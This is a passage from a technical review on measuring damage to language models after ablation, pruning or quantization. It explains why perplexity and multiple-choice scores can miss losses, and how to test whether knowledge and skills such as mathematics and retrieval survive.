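In practice, an ablation can barely change a model's multiple-choice scores while making its written answers much worse. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The average on five multiple-choice tests went from 69.3 to 69.8, but the average on five tasks that require written answers fell from 22.3 to 13.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 48.4 to 36.2. When they removed eight MLP layers instead, the multiple-choice average was 64.3 and the written average was 0.8. Like perplexity, multiple-choice scoring can miss this damage, because the model reads a fixed prompt and makes a single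 decision.

According to He and colleagues, part of the problem arises in the last step of the computation, where a function called softmax turns the model's raw scores for each token into probabilities. They replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version and found that the internal vectors and the raw scores kept almost the same direction, while the probabilities often changed a lot. For example, if the two leading tokens have scores of 10.0 and 9.5 and pruning changes these to 9.7 and 9.8, the cosine similarity between the pairs is 0.9995. But the first token's probability falls from 62% to 48%, so the model now ranks the second token first and will add it to its own context.

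Perplexity can improve even when an ablation badly damages generation. When Jha deleted half of the Qwen model's experts at random, its perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but its score on the programming problems fell from 89.0% to 31.1%. Two other random selections also did badly, bringing the average score to 26.8%. Jha's explanation is that a random half of the experts preserves the overall distribution of next tokens, but routing errors compound during generation until the model repeats itself. That seems plausible, but Jha did not test it separately. The result also does not hold for every model. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the same random deletion raised perplexity from 12.2 to 33.9 and the model scored 9.1%, so a perplexity check would have caught the damage.

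### Models with better perplexity and worse abilities

Perplexity can miss the effects of pruning. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests called LLM-KICK and applied it to compressed versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Perplexity did not change markedly until pruning had removed roughly 45–60% of the weights. But with 30–35% of the weights removed, every pruning method had already lowered the score on factual questions by more than 5% of its original value, although the wrong answers were fluent and coherent. The damage was selective, since models that had lost half their weights could still find answers in a document supplied with the question.

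A more recent study includes many models and a strict comparison. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompressionBench*, gave six AI agents eight hours each to compress three large open models to a set size. The agents could see a perplexity score as they worked. Afterwards a separate program tested each compressed model on 150 new questions, divided equally between GSM8K, programming problems and trivia, and required it to keep 80% of the original's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues ran the same tests on models compressed with a standard quantization method, GPTQ, and on some that other developers had released. Several versions of Qwen3.8 27B came out in the wrong order:

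| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.221 | 74.0% |
| GPTQ, 12 GiB limit | 3.546 | 46.0% |
| Released model, 8 GiB limit | 3.764 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek agent's model, 8 GiB limit | 4.283 | 61.3% |

With 150 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the version with the lowest perplexity did worst of the three. Other comparisons in the study are less certain. As one agent brought its model's perplexity down to within 4.6% of the original's, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72%, a difference of only eight questions out of fifty, while the other two scores improved.

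Perplexity can also give the wrong ranking of how badly a known mechanism is damaged. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 small by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of its heads or neurons, chosen either at random or by the size of their weights. They tested each version on 300 sentences of the Mary and John type, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads. The third column below gives the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

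| Version of GPT-2 small | Perplexity | Right minus wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.54 | 2.942 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads removed at random | 140.10 | −0.706 | 36.4% |
| 30% of neurons removed by weight size | 74.61 | −2.475 | 17.7% |
| 70% of neurons removed by weight size | 18,934 | −0.692 | 42.2% |

The model that lost 30% of its neurons by weight size has the lowest perplexity of these three pruned versions, but it is the worst at the task because it consistently prefers the wrong name. All 26 heads of the circuit are still in place, but the heads that copy a name into the answer now attend to the wrong one. One of them puts 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. Removing 70% of the neurons makes perplexity hundreds of times worse but brings accuracy closer to the 50% expected from guessing, because the model then barely favours either name.

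These results show that perplexity can rank damaged models in the wrong order. They don't show that a damaged model could be mistaken for a healthy one based on its perplexity, because 74.61 is more than six times the intact value and no one would accept such a model. A simple accuracy test also reveals the damage. The cause that Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose is also doubtful. They suggest that pruning removed the largest neurons, which supply information about names, but they describe a method that removes the smallest.

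In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens before and after rounding its weights, and used one fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the model's internal activity in the two runs. An SAE is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment and many easier to interpret than neurons. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation between its activity in the two runs exceeded 0.9. With weights rounded to 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.65%, but 18.7% of the active features failed to survive. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived, and perplexity was 4.0% worse by one procedure and 3.5% better by another.

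All of these features kept a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding degraded them without destroying them. Duan did not test whether the model had lost any ability. The intact model also predicted Wikipedia text badly, with a perplexity of 458.53 by one procedure and 46.39 by the other. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 10.21 for Gemma-3-4B, a somewhat larger model from the next generation, on similar text. The improvement in Duan's model after rounding may therefore be an artefact of the procedure. Still, the study gives researchers reason to be cautious about interpreting an ablated model with an SAE trained on the intact one, because a stable perplexity doesn't show that the features still mean the same thing.

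### What a fluency check can detect

Fluency checks are most useful for finding repetition and gibberish. When He and colleagues removed four attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model still solved a simple word problem about selling clips. With eight removed, it produced a few words followed by code fragments and long strings of digits, so reading one answer would be enough to reject the model.

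Macocco and colleagues found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked judged fluency more closely than an outside model's perplexity did. "The cat sat on the mat" has a ratio of 5/6, while "the cat the cat the cat" has a ratio of 2/6. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio should only be compared between texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues also compared their AI judge with human raters on 1,188 outputs, using a scale from 0 to 2. The scores matched in 1,004 cases and differed by two points in only 15. Kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.62. The judge is therefore good enough for comparing averages over many outputs, but less reliable for a single one.

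A small fluency check can pass a model that performs poorly on other tasks and flag one that performs better. Jha gave every pruned model eight prompts and counted empty or repetitive replies. One version of Gemma passed all eight but solved 9.1% of the programming problems, while a version of Qwen failed one and solved 31.1%.

A larger sample would make these checks more precise, but they would still not measure content. The pruned versions of Vicuna gave false answers in good prose, and an ablation that removes refusals of harmful requests can leave the quality of the writing unchanged.

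### KL divergence and flips as measures of change

KL divergence avoids the cancellation problem. It is never negative, so a change at one position cannot offset a change at another. Perplexity gains much of this advantage if the test text comes from the intact model itself, as in Zhong and colleagues' study. With P for the intact model and Q for the ablated one, as before, the expected rise in loss on a token drawn from P is

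Σ P(x) × [ −log Q(x) + log P(x) ] = KL(P‖Q)

An ablated model can have a lower loss than the intact one on human text, as Jha's randomly pruned model did, but on text sampled from the intact model this can happen only through chance in the sampling.

Flips, which are changes from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, are easier to interpret. Dutta and colleagues explain why many answers can flip while accuracy stays stable. Answers change most easily when the model's two best options have similar probabilities, which is more common when its answer is wrong. After 4-bit quantization of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of its correct answers to a large multiple-choice test changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, it would gain about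 26, so accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points despite 56 flips. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 43% to the flips on the multiple-choice test.

On the same test, KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Felicio examined how the two measures are related in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, counting the positions where the model's most probable next token changed. This is a stricter measure than counting changes from right to wrong. On a given text, the share of these positions grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A small disturbance changes the gap between the two most probable tokens in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

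The conversion from KL divergence to changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts, mainly because researchers average the divergence before taking the square root. Suppose the average over 100 positions is 0.01. If every position has a divergence of 0.01, the square roots add up to 10. If four positions have 0.25 and the rest have none, they add up to 2, so the same average would correspond to about five times as many changed tokens in the first case. In Felicio's data, ordinary prose was closer to the first case and mathematical solutions were closer to the second.

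Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, largely avoids this problem. It is 0.25 in the earlier example, where "dog" and "man" swapped probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Across the 802 copies, the share of changed tokens divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. KL divergence was still reliable for comparing methods on the same model and text, where it misordered only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

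Felicio's rule may not apply to targeted ablation. The rule fits damage that disturbs the scores much as random noise would. Of the nine kinds of damage in the main study, removing whole layers departed from the rule most clearly. Overwriting a head because of its suspected function is even less like random noise than removing layers is.

None of these distances measures ability. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence (0.10 nats) on mathematical problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A distance near zero is good evidence that the model behaves as before on the tested inputs, but a large distance shows only that its behaviour has changed.

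### Rare prompts

KL divergence is never negative, so divergences at different positions cannot cancel, but averaging can still hide a large change at a few of them. If an ablation causes a divergence of 2 nats at one position in 200 and none elsewhere, the average is 0.01 nats, the same as if every position had diverged by 0.01 nats.

The relevant prompts may also be missing from the sample. If one prompt in 10,000 requires a given ability, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The average divergence would then be close to zero however badly the ablation had damaged that ability, and testing more tokens from the same 1,000 prompts would not help. Researchers need to choose prompts that require the ability and report their results separately. On ordinary text, reporting the largest divergences along with the mean helps, since a few very large values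 suggest local damage.

### Where perplexity follows performance

Perplexity needs no labelled answers, takes one pass over a text and can detect much smaller changes than an accuracy test can. It often makes a model's collapse obvious. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports a perplexity of 10.18 for the intact Gemma-3-12B. A method that deletes whole layers raised this to 14.42 at a pruning ratio of 0.0625 and to about 7 trillion at 0.375.

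Smaller changes can be informative too. The full results of Zhong and colleagues cover 47 compressed models, of which the agents made 36. Grouped by how far perplexity rose above the original's, they divide as follows:

| Rise in perplexity | Models | Models that kept at least 80% of the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 7 |
| More than 50% | 5 | 0 |

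The five models in the last row scored below 24%, while the originals scored between 74% and 85%. (One of the thirteen in the middle row ran out of time during the accuracy test.) Perplexity therefore identified the best and worst models correctly but was a poor guide to those in between. The cut-offs may not hold in general, because the perplexity test used text that the original models had written, which rules out most cancellation, and because a model could pass after losing nearly a fifth of its average accuracy, or much more on one of the three tasks.

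How well perplexity tracks performance also depends on the task. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. For classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, ranking the six models by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the same order as ranking them by average loss of performance. The two rankings differed for questions that require calculations from financial reports. GPTQ had lower perplexity than AWQ, another quantization method, but did worse on all the numerical tests.

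The format of the tasks may explain some of this. Ye and colleagues scored classification from the probabilities of the possible labels, so the model only had to write for the numerical questions, where it wrote out its reasoning. The original model hit the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of the questions it answered in writing. The most damaged pruned model hit it on about 45%, usually because it was repeating itself or had strayed from the problem.

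### Rejecting or passing a model on perplexity

A large rise in perplexity is enough to reject the claim that an ablated model is generally unimpaired, provided that both models are tested on the same text in the same format and the intact model predicts that text reasonably well. Jha found that including the markers Gemma-4 uses to separate turns in a conversation raised the intact model's perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, although that model solved 92.7% of the programming problems. A high perplexity on its own may therefore reflect the format of the text.

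High perplexity on ordinary text can justify rejecting the general claim that an ablated model still works, but it doesn't refute the claim that the remaining parts can do one task. For example, a version of GPT-2 small completed acronyms with only two working heads. Researchers who ablate nearly everything outside a circuit often report the share of the lost performance that the circuit recovers, but that score also has problems.

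A small rise in perplexity is rarely enough to show that a model still works, but it does limit how many tokens in the test text can have become much harder to predict. If the average loss rose by 0.02 nats and no token improved, the loss can have risen by 1 nat or more on at most 2% of tokens, and by 4 nats or more on at most 0.5%. This limit doesn't hold if some tokens improved. KL divergence gives a limit that holds even then, because it is never negative. If it averages 0.02 nats, at most 2% of positions can have a divergence of 1 nat or more.

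A researcher can tighten the limit by testing on text where the ability matters more often. If 20% of the tokens depend on it instead of 0.5%, the same added loss of 4 nats on each of those tokens raises perplexity from 8.0 to 17.8, which would be hard to miss. But to choose such a text, the researcher has to decide in advance which ability might be missing, and the test still doesn't require the model to write its own answer.

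## Testing whether knowledge survives

To find out whether a model has lost knowledge after an ablation, researchers have to ask it questions with known answers. Wang and Bagci tried to avoid this by estimating a damaged model's drop in accuracy from its perplexity or from its KL divergence from the intact model. They fitted each estimate on seven models and tested it on an eighth, and both did worse than always guessing the average drop.

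### Choosing the questions

The test should start from questions that the intact model answers correctly, because an ablation can't remove a fact the model never knew. One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, though. Suppose the intact model samples its answers and gets certain questions right 60% of the time. If a researcher selects those questions after one right answer each and asks them again, about 40% will look lost even if the ablation did nothing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask each question eight times and count it as passed only if more than half of the gradable answers are right. The selected questions can only reveal losses, so the researcher should also test the ablated model on the remaining questions to count answers that become right.

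Their test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Four give no answer options or context and ask for the fact in two wordings and in both directions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played its first gig. Four more are multiple-choice versions of these. The last two show the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and ask it to supply the rest, again without options.

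A wrong answer to a direct question after an ablation doesn't show that the fact is missing, because even intact models fail to recall facts they can supply in context. Calderon and colleagues, who tested only intact models, found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts in their original context but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when asked directly. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro could supply 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages in context, and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it could supply in context, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the common ones without help.

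The test also needs control questions in the same format whose answers appear in the prompt. Wang and Bagci list twelve keys with three-digit codes and ask for one of the codes. If an ablated model fails here too, it may have lost the ability to read the prompt or follow the instruction, so its wrong answers about capitals are only weak evidence that it lost knowledge of geography.

### How accuracy falls as damage increases

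Wang and Bagci tested eight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and applied each of seven kinds of damage at several strengths. Four kinds were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing MLP neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods: GPTQ and two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. The 16 tasks had 300 questions each and included naming capitals, answering science questions and adding two-digit numbers.

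Each task came in four formats. In the multiple-choice format, the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers. In the other three, the model wrote the answer alone, inside a JSON template, or twice, separated by a comma.

For each model and kind of damage, they fitted the formula

c = exp(−n × h)

where c is retention, corrected for chance. The strength of the damage, h, is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of one task in one format. If one task has four times the n of another, its retention is the other's raised to the fourth power. When the sturdier task keeps 80% of its score, the more fragile one keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%. The formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the logarithm of retention.

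The values of n agreed across different kinds of damage, which is evidence that tasks fail in a similar order under each. A good fit alone wouldn't show this, because each fit had its own values of n. Between two kinds of random damage to the same model, the fragilities of the tasks had a median correlation of 0.90, and compression mostly followed the same order. Recall of capitals was among the last abilities to fail, while questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, were more fragile than the average task even when they tested knowledge. Each extra number in an addition made it more fragile.

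Wang and Bagci explain much of this order by the intact model's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong option. If damage shifts this gap by a random amount of typical size σ, the chance that the right answer stays ahead depends only on the margin divided by σ. Combined with the fitted formula, this implies that n is proportional to a negative power of the margin. The median estimate of the exponent was −1.95, so halving a task's margin would make it about four times as fragile. They derived this from data they had already seen, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

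The format also had a large effect. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large for writing the answer as for choosing it, 2.5 times as large for JSON and 8 times as large for writing the answer twice. At those ratios, damage that leaves 80% of a multiple-choice score would leave about 72%, 57% and 17% in the other formats. Much of the difference doesn't reflect lost knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A knowledge test should therefore count template errors separately from wrong answers. The advantage of choosing over writing also depends on the scoring. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for all written answers, choosing held up better in only five of the eight models.

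The order is not always shared. Under GPTQ, the order in one model barely correlated with the order in another (median 0.095, against 0.924 for Wanda). For long written answers, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) had roughly the same place in the order under noise as under pruning, below the 75% that Wang and Bagci had required in advance.

The most relevant limit for ablation comes from a small control experiment that removed consecutive layers near the end of the model instead of random ones. It produced measurable results in only three models, too few for the planned test. The order of failure correlated with the order under noise at 0.54, 0.53 and −0.04, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the random kinds of damage. Damage concentrated in one place may therefore cause failures in a different order.

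The shared order is still useful as a baseline. If a researcher ablates a few heads and the model loses obscure facts but keeps the capitals, almost any damage might have done the same. Losing the capitals first would be much better evidence that those heads have something to do with capitals.

### Rare answers and obscure subjects

Wang and Bagci found that, within a task, facts with rare answers tended to fail first. They measured a fact's survival as the share of damaged versions of the model that still gave the right answer. Among capitals that the intact model knew, survival had a median correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital occur together in Dolma, an open collection of training text. For science questions, survival had a correlation of 0.38 with the frequency of the answer. The correlation was 0.08 for codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, which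 suggests that rarity matters mainly when a model has to recall the answer. The first two correlations are moderate, so many rare facts outlast common ones.

When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one that appears more often in Dolma than the right one. A model can therefore get a common answer right by defaulting to common names, so questions with rare answers are a stricter test.

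Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They compressed three models and grouped questions by the popularity of the person or thing asked about. The models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about obscure subjects. With 5% of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.1% of its right answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about better-known ones.

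Wang and Bagci reply that a fact's survival depends on how common the answer is, regardless of how popular the subject is. An obscure person's occupation may be "politician", which a damaged model might say anyway. In their data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when they held the capital's constant. They also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew, but the losses just quoted are shares of answers that were right before the ablation, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, which showed a less consistent pattern on a second set of questions. Until someone reanalyses those data, a knowledge test should record how common both the subject and the answer are.

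### Answers that a model recognises but no longer writes

*The Benchmark Illusion* tests a model on two forms of the same question before and after pruning. Its main experiment used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages. The analysis kept only the questions that the intact model got right both when it wrote the answer and when it chose among four options.

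After pruning, the model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic and 12% in English. It failed few questions in both multiple-choice and written form. When only the written answer failed, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's 151,936 possible next tokens, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so it misses an answer whose first token has slipped to third.

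Random sampling and adding a solved example to the prompt each recovered some of the answers. When the pruned model failed under greedy decoding, at least one of ten random samples contained the right answer 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for the intact model's failures. Adding one solved example shrank the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali, the gap shrank only from 10.0 to 7.5, and sampling recovered just 12% of failures, so more of the loss there may reflect missing knowledge.

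These results are limited evidence about stored facts. Every prompt included the passage containing the answer, so the experiment tested reading comprehension. The wrong options were answers to other questions, and many probably did not appear in the passage. The model could then choose correctly by finding the option that did. The scoring may also have been too strict. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which was marked wrong although it is only less precise. Calderon and colleagues give such answers a separate grade.

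The effect was larger in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini than in Qwen3-8B. But in the smallest Qwen3 models, pruning damaged multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written answers.

### Telling erased knowledge from demoted knowledge

*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) gives two explanations for a compressed model's wrong answers. The knowledge may be forgotten, so that it has to be put back, or displaced, so that a suitable prompt can still reach it. In an ablated model, the overwritten component may itself hold the fact, and switching it back on would restore the answer. A fact therefore counts as erased here if the remaining parts of the model can't supply it, and as demoted if they still give the right answer a high score but give another answer a higher one.

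No single test separates the two, but a researcher can put each failed question through a sequence of easier ones:

| Test | What success supports | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer without options | The model can still recall the fact directly | The fact is erased or demoted, or the model has lost the format |
| Multiple choice | The model still prefers the right answer to these alternatives | Erasure, if the model still passes control questions in this format |
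| Ten sampled answers | The fact is demoted, if success is more common than on control questions | The answer is improbable with this prompt |
| One worked example on another fact | The model needed help with the task or the format | A missing format is a less likely cause |
| Brief retraining on other facts | The remaining parts still held the fact | Erasure becomes more likely, but is not proved |

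Multiple choice and sampling both need a correction for luck. If an ablated model gets 40% of its failed questions right with four options, the usual correction for chance halves that to 20%. Luck matters more with ten samples. If a question has 20 plausible answers and the model picks among them at random, it will give the right one at least once 40% of the time. The researcher should run the same test on similar questions that the intact model could not answer, and compare the two rates.

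If a model can reason before answering, another test is whether reasoning helps it recover facts it can't recall directly. In intact models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model could supply in context but not recall directly, and far fewer of the others. An ablated model may fail this test, though, because the ablation has damaged its reasoning.

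### What brief retraining can show

Retraining is the most powerful of these tests and the easiest to misread. If a researcher trains the ablated model on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and it then answers correctly, the training may have taught it the fact. The ablation must also stay in place throughout, or the component will supply its old output again.

A better design trains the model on some of the lost facts and tests it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. The test facts could not be inferred from the training facts, yet retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy, so the information must have remained in the weights. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the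 original performance by training on unrelated data.

Held-out questions reveal less about whether knowledge survived an ablation when a rule connects them to the retraining questions. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test that retrains a model on 57 additions and holds out 24. If only the 57 recover, the model has memorised those answers. If the other 24 recover as well, the model can add again, but it may have relearned the rule from the examples. Capital cities avoid this problem because learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help a model name the capital of Mongolia.

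Unlearning may be a poor guide to other kinds of damage, because it can suppress knowledge without removing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that when training on unrelated material restored the unlearned knowledge, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning. Ablation leaves no such path to reverse, because it does not change the other weights. After pruning, recovery can depend heavily on the retraining material. In *ShortOPD* (2026), a pruned Qwen3-4B recovered to 62.70 on GSM8K when the retraining included mathematics, but only to 8.04 when it did not.

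The speed of relearning is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then went through further training that suppressed some of its rules. Relearning the simplest level of rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because the networks first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the knowledge was erased. Fast relearning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the model takes longer to learn comparable facts it never knew, such as the capitals of invented countries.

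### Whether facts or reasoning fail first

Studies disagree about whether compressing a model damages its knowledge first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that recall of facts fails early. They pruned six models and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The limit was 30–40% for questions that relied on memory, 50–60% when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 70% when the passage contradicted the real fact and the model had to follow the passage. With 60–70% of their weights removed, models could still learn a classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt.

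The models wrote all these answers, and Jin and colleagues scored them by exact match, so answer format doesn't explain the gap between questions with and without a passage. The classification results are less reliable, because guessing earns 25% or 50% on those tasks, so a 5% fall in the raw score removes more than 5% of the score above chance. None of the tasks required long chains of reasoning.

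von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, concluded that compression largely preserves knowledge and damages reasoning. After Wanda had removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, their knowledge score stood at 83.66% of the original and their reasoning score at 40.15%. But they measured knowledge by multiple choice and most of the reasoning by written solutions, without correcting for chance. Correcting their MMLU scores, with chance at 25%, changes the picture for some versions of the model:

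| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, raw retention | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Wanda, two of every four weights removed | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights removed | 46% | 9% | 12% |
| Half the layers removed, then retrained | 99% | 99% | 39% |

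The advantage of knowledge over mathematics disappears in the second and fourth rows, shrinks in the first and third, and stays the same in the last. The correction also doesn't remove the difference in format, since the model only chooses an option in the knowledge test but writes a whole solution in the mathematics test. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a hard science test in their reasoning group held up better than the mathematics because it was multiple choice.

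Wang and Bagci argue that such differences in format and scoring explain much of the disagreement between studies. They recomputed 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. Their recalculations did not cover Jin and colleagues' study or *UNICOMP*. They add that recall of facts is not a single ability, since models still recall well-known capitals after damage that removes rarer facts.

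This explanation doesn't settle whether reasoning is more fragile than knowledge. Wang and Bagci's order did not hold when tested on long answers, and written mathematics became more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models they checked. The order can also depend on how engineers choose which weights to prune. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead of general web text to choose which weights to keep, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% on GSM8K, up from 36.9%, and its knowledge scores held steady.

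How much knowledge a model loses may also depend on which weights are removed. In LLaMA-13B, Jin and colleagues found that pruning 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy on trivia questions by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights, while both reduced the model's ability to learn rules from examples by similar amounts. The comparison was unequal because the model has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights. Still, the result is a reason to test both recalled facts and facts given in the prompt after any ablation of MLP blocks.

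## Testing whether skills survive

After an ablation, a model can keep its stored knowledge but lose the ability to work with new material. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) disabled 50 attention heads in Qwen3-8B. The model could still add two numbers and match cities to countries, but its score on questions about a long document fell from 0.401 to 0.000. A skill is a procedure that has to work on unfamiliar inputs, so a test of a skill must require the model to carry out the procedure.

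### A test for each skill

Researchers who study damaged models mostly reuse existing benchmarks. These cover six common skills:

| Skill | Test | What counts as success | What a short or multiple-choice test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, or the harder MATH problems for stronger models | The right final answer after a written solution | Errors that build up over many steps |
| Code | MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems | The program passes its tests | Programs that look right but fail when run |
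| Function calling | BFCL v3, where the model must call a software function | The right function name and arguments | The right choice of function in a malformed call |
| Instruction following | IFEval, whose prompts set checkable conditions such as a word limit | The answer meets every condition | Good content that ignores the conditions |
| Learning from examples | Ten input–output pairs, then a new input | The right output for the new input | Answers the model knew without the examples |
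| Retrieval | NoLiMa, where the question and the relevant sentence may share no words | Overlap with the right answer | Failures that appear only in long texts |

The problems also need to be hard enough for an ablation to lower the score, and recent models solve nearly everything in some of the older sets. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. It ran each problem 16 times.

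### Five heads that matter for mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues developed a quick way of finding the heads that a skill depends on, which they describe in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ablating each one separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Their method needs about 100:

1. Take 100 GSM8K problems.
2. Make 100 ablated versions of the model. Each has a random 2% of its heads set to zero, with every head ablated about equally often.
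3. Score each version on the problems.
4. Fit a regression that predicts a version's score from the heads it lacks.
5. Zero the five heads with the most negative coefficients together, and run the full benchmarks.

The regression assumes that the effects of ablating several heads add up:

score of version i = b + Σ x(j) × A(i, j) + error

Here A(i, j) is 1 if version i lacks head j and 0 otherwise, x(j) is the effect of ablating head j, and b is the estimated score of the intact model. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 scores, many solutions fit equally well. The researchers therefore use Lasso, a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of x(j), which favours solutions with few non-zero effects.

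Suppose a model has four heads and scores 80% when intact. It scores 50% without heads 1 and 2, 50% without heads 1 and 3, and 80% without heads 2 and 4 or without heads 3 and 4. One explanation is that ablating head 1 lowers the score by 30 points and ablating the other heads has no effect. Another is that ablating head 2 lowers the score by 30 points, ablating head 3 also lowers it by 30, and ablating head 4 raises it by 30. The absolute effects add up to 30 in the first explanation and 90 in the second, so Lasso selects the first.

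The additive assumption makes the method likely to miss a pair of heads that can substitute for each other. For any given pair, there is only about a 4% chance that at least one of the 100 versions lacks both heads.

The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's scores changed, in percentage points. The general score averages four multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The arithmetic score comes from a separate set of sums.

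| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads, zeroed | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five mathematics heads, mean-ablated | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, zeroed | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Ablating the mathematics heads did no more general damage than ablating random heads, which is good evidence of specificity. The random result for GSM8K has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so some random sets must have done much more damage than others. A single random set would therefore have been a poor control.

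The ablation probably damaged mathematics at least as much as writing. GSM8K requires written solutions, but Arithmetic compares the probabilities of possible answers, and its score fell even further. The general tests are all multiple-choice, so their score doesn't show that other written skills survived. A test such as IFEval would be a better check.

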